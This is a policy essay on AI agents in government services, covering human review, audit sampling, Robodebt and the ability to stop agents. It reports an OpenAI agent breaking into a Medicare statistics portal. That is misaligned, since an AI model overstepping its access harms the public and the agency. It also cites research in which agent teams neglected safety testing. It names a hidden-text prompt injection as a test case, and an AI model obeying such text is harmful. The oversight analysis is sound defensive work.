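People already use AI to write to governments. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions in which AI may have caused a surge in submissions, mostly by making text easier to write. Some German social courts blame AI-generated claims for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025.

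### What the guidance asks for

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends using agents mainly for narrow internal tasks, with public servants making final decisions and authorising consequential actions. One of its two main principles, bounded autonomy, is to limit the data an agent can read, the tools it can use and the actions it can take. The other, recoverability, is that staff can pause the agent, see what it did and fix any problems it caused.

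The Australian Government's *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires agencies to make a human accountable for decisions that result from an agent's work. It allows oversight "in the loop", which usually means approving actions beforehand, or "on the loop", which means watching the agent and intervening when necessary. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) describes the human role as shifting from doing tasks to managing agents.

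These are sensible controls, but an agency could have all of them without knowing how often its agent is wrong.

### Which old problems would agents inherit?

An agent can apply an unlawful rule as easily as older software can. If Robodebt's officials had told an agent to average people's income, it could have sent each person a clear and courteous letter about a false debt. A capable agent might have pointed out the legal problem, but the officials had already disregarded lawyers who did so.

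Agents could, however, restore the inquiries that Robodebt dropped by cheaply contacting thousands of employers to ask when each person had worked. Managers would still have to tell the agents to look for evidence instead of treating silence as agreement.

Human review of AI agents could be as nominal as it was for earlier automated systems. An official who approves an agent's action after reading only the agent's account of it has checked very little. Kémy Adé's refusal letter contained false job duties despite an officer's reported verification. The Government of Canada warns that employees under pressure of work may start to treat recommendations as decisions and lose the skills they need to notice mistakes.

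An agency could also ignore what appeals show about the system as a whole, as Robodebt's department did, or fail to measure side effects. For example, if an agent chooses which file to work on next, some groups may wait longer, as Haitian applicants did under Canada's spousal tool.

### Many small actions and no decision to sign

Suppose an agent emails an old address to ask Ana for her April payslip. It waits 14 days, records that she did not respond, marks her claim as abandoned and closes it. None of these steps is a refusal, so no official has a decision to approve and Ana may have nothing to appeal.

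Canada's guide describes a similar hypothetical failure. An agent meant only to draft replies to the public starts closing cases during a busy period, because the case system automatically treats certain replies as resolving the case. In the guide's safer version, the agent cannot send replies or change a case's status. If it triggers a closure anyway, it pauses and alerts staff, who reopen the affected cases using a procedure they have tested.

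The guide also recommends human confirmation whenever an agent sends, publishes, spends or changes a record, unless the effect is minor and easy to reverse. That could overwhelm an office. If an agent handled 5,000 cases a day and took 20 such actions in each, staff would have to confirm 100,000 actions a day. At 30 seconds each, this would take 833 hours, or a full day's work for about 110 people. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture has already called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

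An agency therefore has to choose which actions need human review. Stopping a payment and closing a claim are obvious candidates. Recording something adverse about a claimant should be another, given the harm done by the misread Dutch tick box. Australia's immigration department promises human review before any AI system makes a decision or takes an action affecting an individual, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs*. The department would struggle to keep that promise if an agent sent thousands of emails a day.

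Agents can also give fluent reasons for everything they do. The Australian rules suggest asking a model to "think step-by-step" and keeping the result as a record of its reasoning. This record can help staff find where a case went wrong, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer, as Worledge and colleagues noted of language models' explanations.

Auditors can test an agent by running it on copies of a file that differ only in, say, the applicant's nationality, much as journalists did with Rotterdam's fraud model. An agent may give different answers to the same file, so they would need to run each copy many times. Agents are easier to audit this way than officials, who would remember the first copy. For the test to work, the agency has to keep the version of the agent it used and the records as they stood at the time of the decision.

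Agencies also need their own monitoring, because a supplier may be slow to notice or report a problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (Stone, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, 2026). OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to tell the government (Stone, 2026). Its warning went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

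### When several agents share the work

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that an agency could get more review without more staff by having one AI agent check others. In such a setup, one agent might handle the documents, another the calculation and a third the letter, while a fourth checks their work.

Researchers compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent divided a software project among eight others. In one project, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

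Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, about 35 points with two other models, and five points or less with the remaining two. More capable models do not consistently have larger gaps, though. When the project was a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

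The researchers attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it would miss patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the AI model that identified the behaviours in the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

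Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis project, telling every agent that it was responsible for safety was not enough either. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification and give one agent the job of making the whole system safe, with permission to change any part of it.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and their agents wrote software instead of deciding claims. But agencies also set conflicting goals, such as cutting fraud and paying people quickly. An agency that relies on a checking agent should measure how many errors the whole team of agents lets through, since a team with a checker can still be less safe than one agent working alone.

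### Green's case against relying on reviewers

A more basic objection is that promising human review can make a bad system acceptable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

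Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and often override software in harmful ways. Explanations and training do not solve the problem.

The second flaw follows from the first. When critics object that a tool is inaccurate or unfair, the agency can reply that an official has the final say. The agency then uses the tool without fixing it, and can blame the official if it harms someone. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it only a "second opinion" when defending it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the technology was wrong 96% of the time.

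Before an agency adopts a tool for important decisions, Green would require it first to explain in writing why the tool is suitable. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software was. For others, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. If people are to work with the tool, the agency would run experiments to test how well they do so, ideally first with members of the public and then with officials. It would publish the results, and could adopt the tool only if the public or a democratically accountable body approved.

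Later evidence is slightly more favorable to reviewers than Green's assessment. In the Colorado trial, social workers made good use of a risk score. This finding still supports Green's proposal, because it took a trial to establish it.

The proposal has two drawbacks. Approval takes time, and people have to live with the existing error rate while they wait. A test before launch also covers only one version of an agent, whose behaviour can change when the supplier updates the model. The State of Oklahoma's standard for agents requires continuous oversight because approval at a single point in time is not enough. An agency could test an agent before launch and repeat the test after every major update.

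### When a reviewer makes the result worse

Another objection to human oversight policies is that a capable agent may make fewer mistakes than the official who checks it. Suppose an agent decides 10,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. An official reviews them all, corrects 60 of the mistakes and wrongly changes 2% of the 9,900 correct results, or 198. With the 40 mistakes the official missed, the total rises from 100 to 238.

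The same official would reduce errors if the agent were less accurate. If the agent got 1,000 of 10,000 claims wrong, and the official corrected 600 of those but wrongly changed 2% of the other 9,000, errors would fall from 1,000 to 580. Review that reduces errors in an agency's first system could therefore add them as the models improve.

Human review could easily make decisions worse. The Los Angeles caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots would have done better by copying the chatbots' answers. Green accepts that too much human involvement could have this effect where a decision needs little discretion and the software is trustworthy.

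But an agency needs evidence before it can rely on this argument. A high score on a test of benefit rules does not show that an agent asks claimants for the right documents or notices that two records belong to the same person. An agent's mistakes may also be more concentrated than those of officials. If an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and all of them involve people with two employers, the average error rate of 1% hides a serious failure for that group.

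Officials could instead review only the most harmful outcomes, such as refusals and stopped payments. If they can only reverse these decisions, a poor reviewer may approve some claims that should have failed, but cannot take money from anyone the agent would have paid. The agency could measure the agent's accuracy separately by having officials decide a random sample of cases again, without their decisions automatically replacing the agent's.

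### Requirements that outsiders can test

Few of the laws on automated decisions require agencies to take such measurements. An auditor should be able to test an agency's oversight without relying on the agency's description of it.

Legal clearance comes first, because an unlawful rule is unacceptable however accurately the agent applies it. Lawyers who do not report to the project's managers should approve each rule the agent applies and publish their reasons. They should also write test cases with the correct legal answers. For example, a case about a labourer who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half would have exposed the error in Robodebt's income averaging. The auditor would run the current agent on these cases and check that the legal approval covers the current version of the law.

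The agency also needs a quality-assurance sample of cases that officials decide without seeing the agent's answers. Unlike Canada's checks on automatic visa approvals, the sample should include refusals and cases that ended without a decision, such as Ana's abandoned claim. In some cases, officials should contact the claimant and collect the evidence themselves, because an official who sees only the file the agent compiled cannot discover a letter that the agent never asked for.

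### How many cases to check

If an agent gets a share *p* of its cases wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 2% and a sample of 149 cases, this is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 4.9%. The agency therefore has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Rarer errors need much larger samples:

| True error rate | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error |
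|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A sample of 149 cases is manageable. If each case takes two hours, reviewing them would occupy one official for about two months. A sample of 2,995 would occupy three or four officials for a year. The larger sample may still be worthwhile for an agent that decides a million cases, because an error rate of 0.1% would affect 1,000 people.

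A small sample can reveal errors without showing precisely how common they are. If officials find three errors in 149 cases, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%. In a million cases, that would mean errors affecting between 5,000 and 60,000 people. If officials find no errors in a sample of that size, the rate is probably below 2%, but the agent may still make mistakes.

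The calculation also assumes that the officials recognise every error. If they notice only four in five, the agency needs 186 cases instead of 149. Having two officials review each case and examining their disagreements would help find errors that one of them missed.

Small groups are the hardest to protect. Suppose 3% of applicants come from one country, and the agent gets a fifth of their cases wrong but all other cases right. A random sample of 149 would include only four or five of these applicants and would have a 41% chance of containing none of the errors. The agency would need to draw a separate sample of applicants from that country. It cannot do this for every possible group, so it should start with groups whose complaints or waiting times suggest a problem.

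### Testing the reviewers

A random sample of an accurate agent's decisions contains few errors, so it provides little evidence of whether reviewers would catch them. An agency can measure this directly by planting errors in fictional claims. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between about 67% and 89%.

The planted errors should include missing evidence and misleading emphasis as well as invented facts. The agency should repeat the test every few months to see whether reviewers are becoming less alert.

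It should also test the agent with difficult files, such as one that contains two people with the same name, or one that includes a document with hidden text telling the agent to approve the claim. Canada's guide warns about hidden instructions and recommends testing agents with hostile material before launch.

The agency also needs to log every override, including the agent's proposal, the evidence the reviewer opened, the change and the reason for it. The guide recommends storing an agent's logs where the agent cannot alter them. A panel could then re-decide a random sample of overridden cases without knowing which answer came from the agent. If reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, the agency can change their training or limit which results they may alter.

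### Correcting and stopping the system

When someone wins an appeal, the agency should find out whether the same fault affected other people. Suppose the café where Ana works changes its name, and the agent treats the new name as a second job and counts her wages twice. As well as correcting Ana's award, the agency should search for other claimants whose employers have changed names, correct any awards with the same error without waiting for complaints, and repay any money it took.

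Detailed logs would make it much easier than it was with paper files to find other people in the same position as someone who won an appeal. An auditor could pick 20 successful appeals and check what the agency did for everyone else in the same position. An auditor who checked Robodebt this way in 2017 would have found that the agency had done nothing for them.

AI may also make appeals better at revealing mistakes, because people who could not write an appeal alone can now get help. But agencies may respond to the extra work by making appeals harder. Schmitz and colleagues find that obstacles such as fees are the quickest way to stop a flood of submissions but often reduce fair access to services. If 500 people appeal against the same mistake, fixing it for everyone should also save the agency work.

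Finally, a named person must be able to stop the agent. Canada's guide calls for a clearly named role, a deputy for absences and an off switch outside the agent's control. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) says that authorised staff must be able to pause or stop an agent. Green's argument implies that an official who is responsible for an agent but has no authority over it may only be there to take the blame.

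The authority to stop a system may not be enough either. Senior people could have stopped Robodebt, but they were under pressure to deliver its savings. The person who can stop an agent should not also be responsible for meeting a savings target. The agency should publish in advance the findings that would require a pause, such as a ruling that a rule is unlawful or an error rate above a set limit.

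An auditor can test the off switch with an unannounced drill that checks how long the agent takes to stop and whether staff can find every case it was working on. Staff should also show that they can keep paying existing claimants while the agent is off. Otherwise, a manager who suspects a fault would have to choose between letting the agent keep running and leaving thousands of people without rent money.
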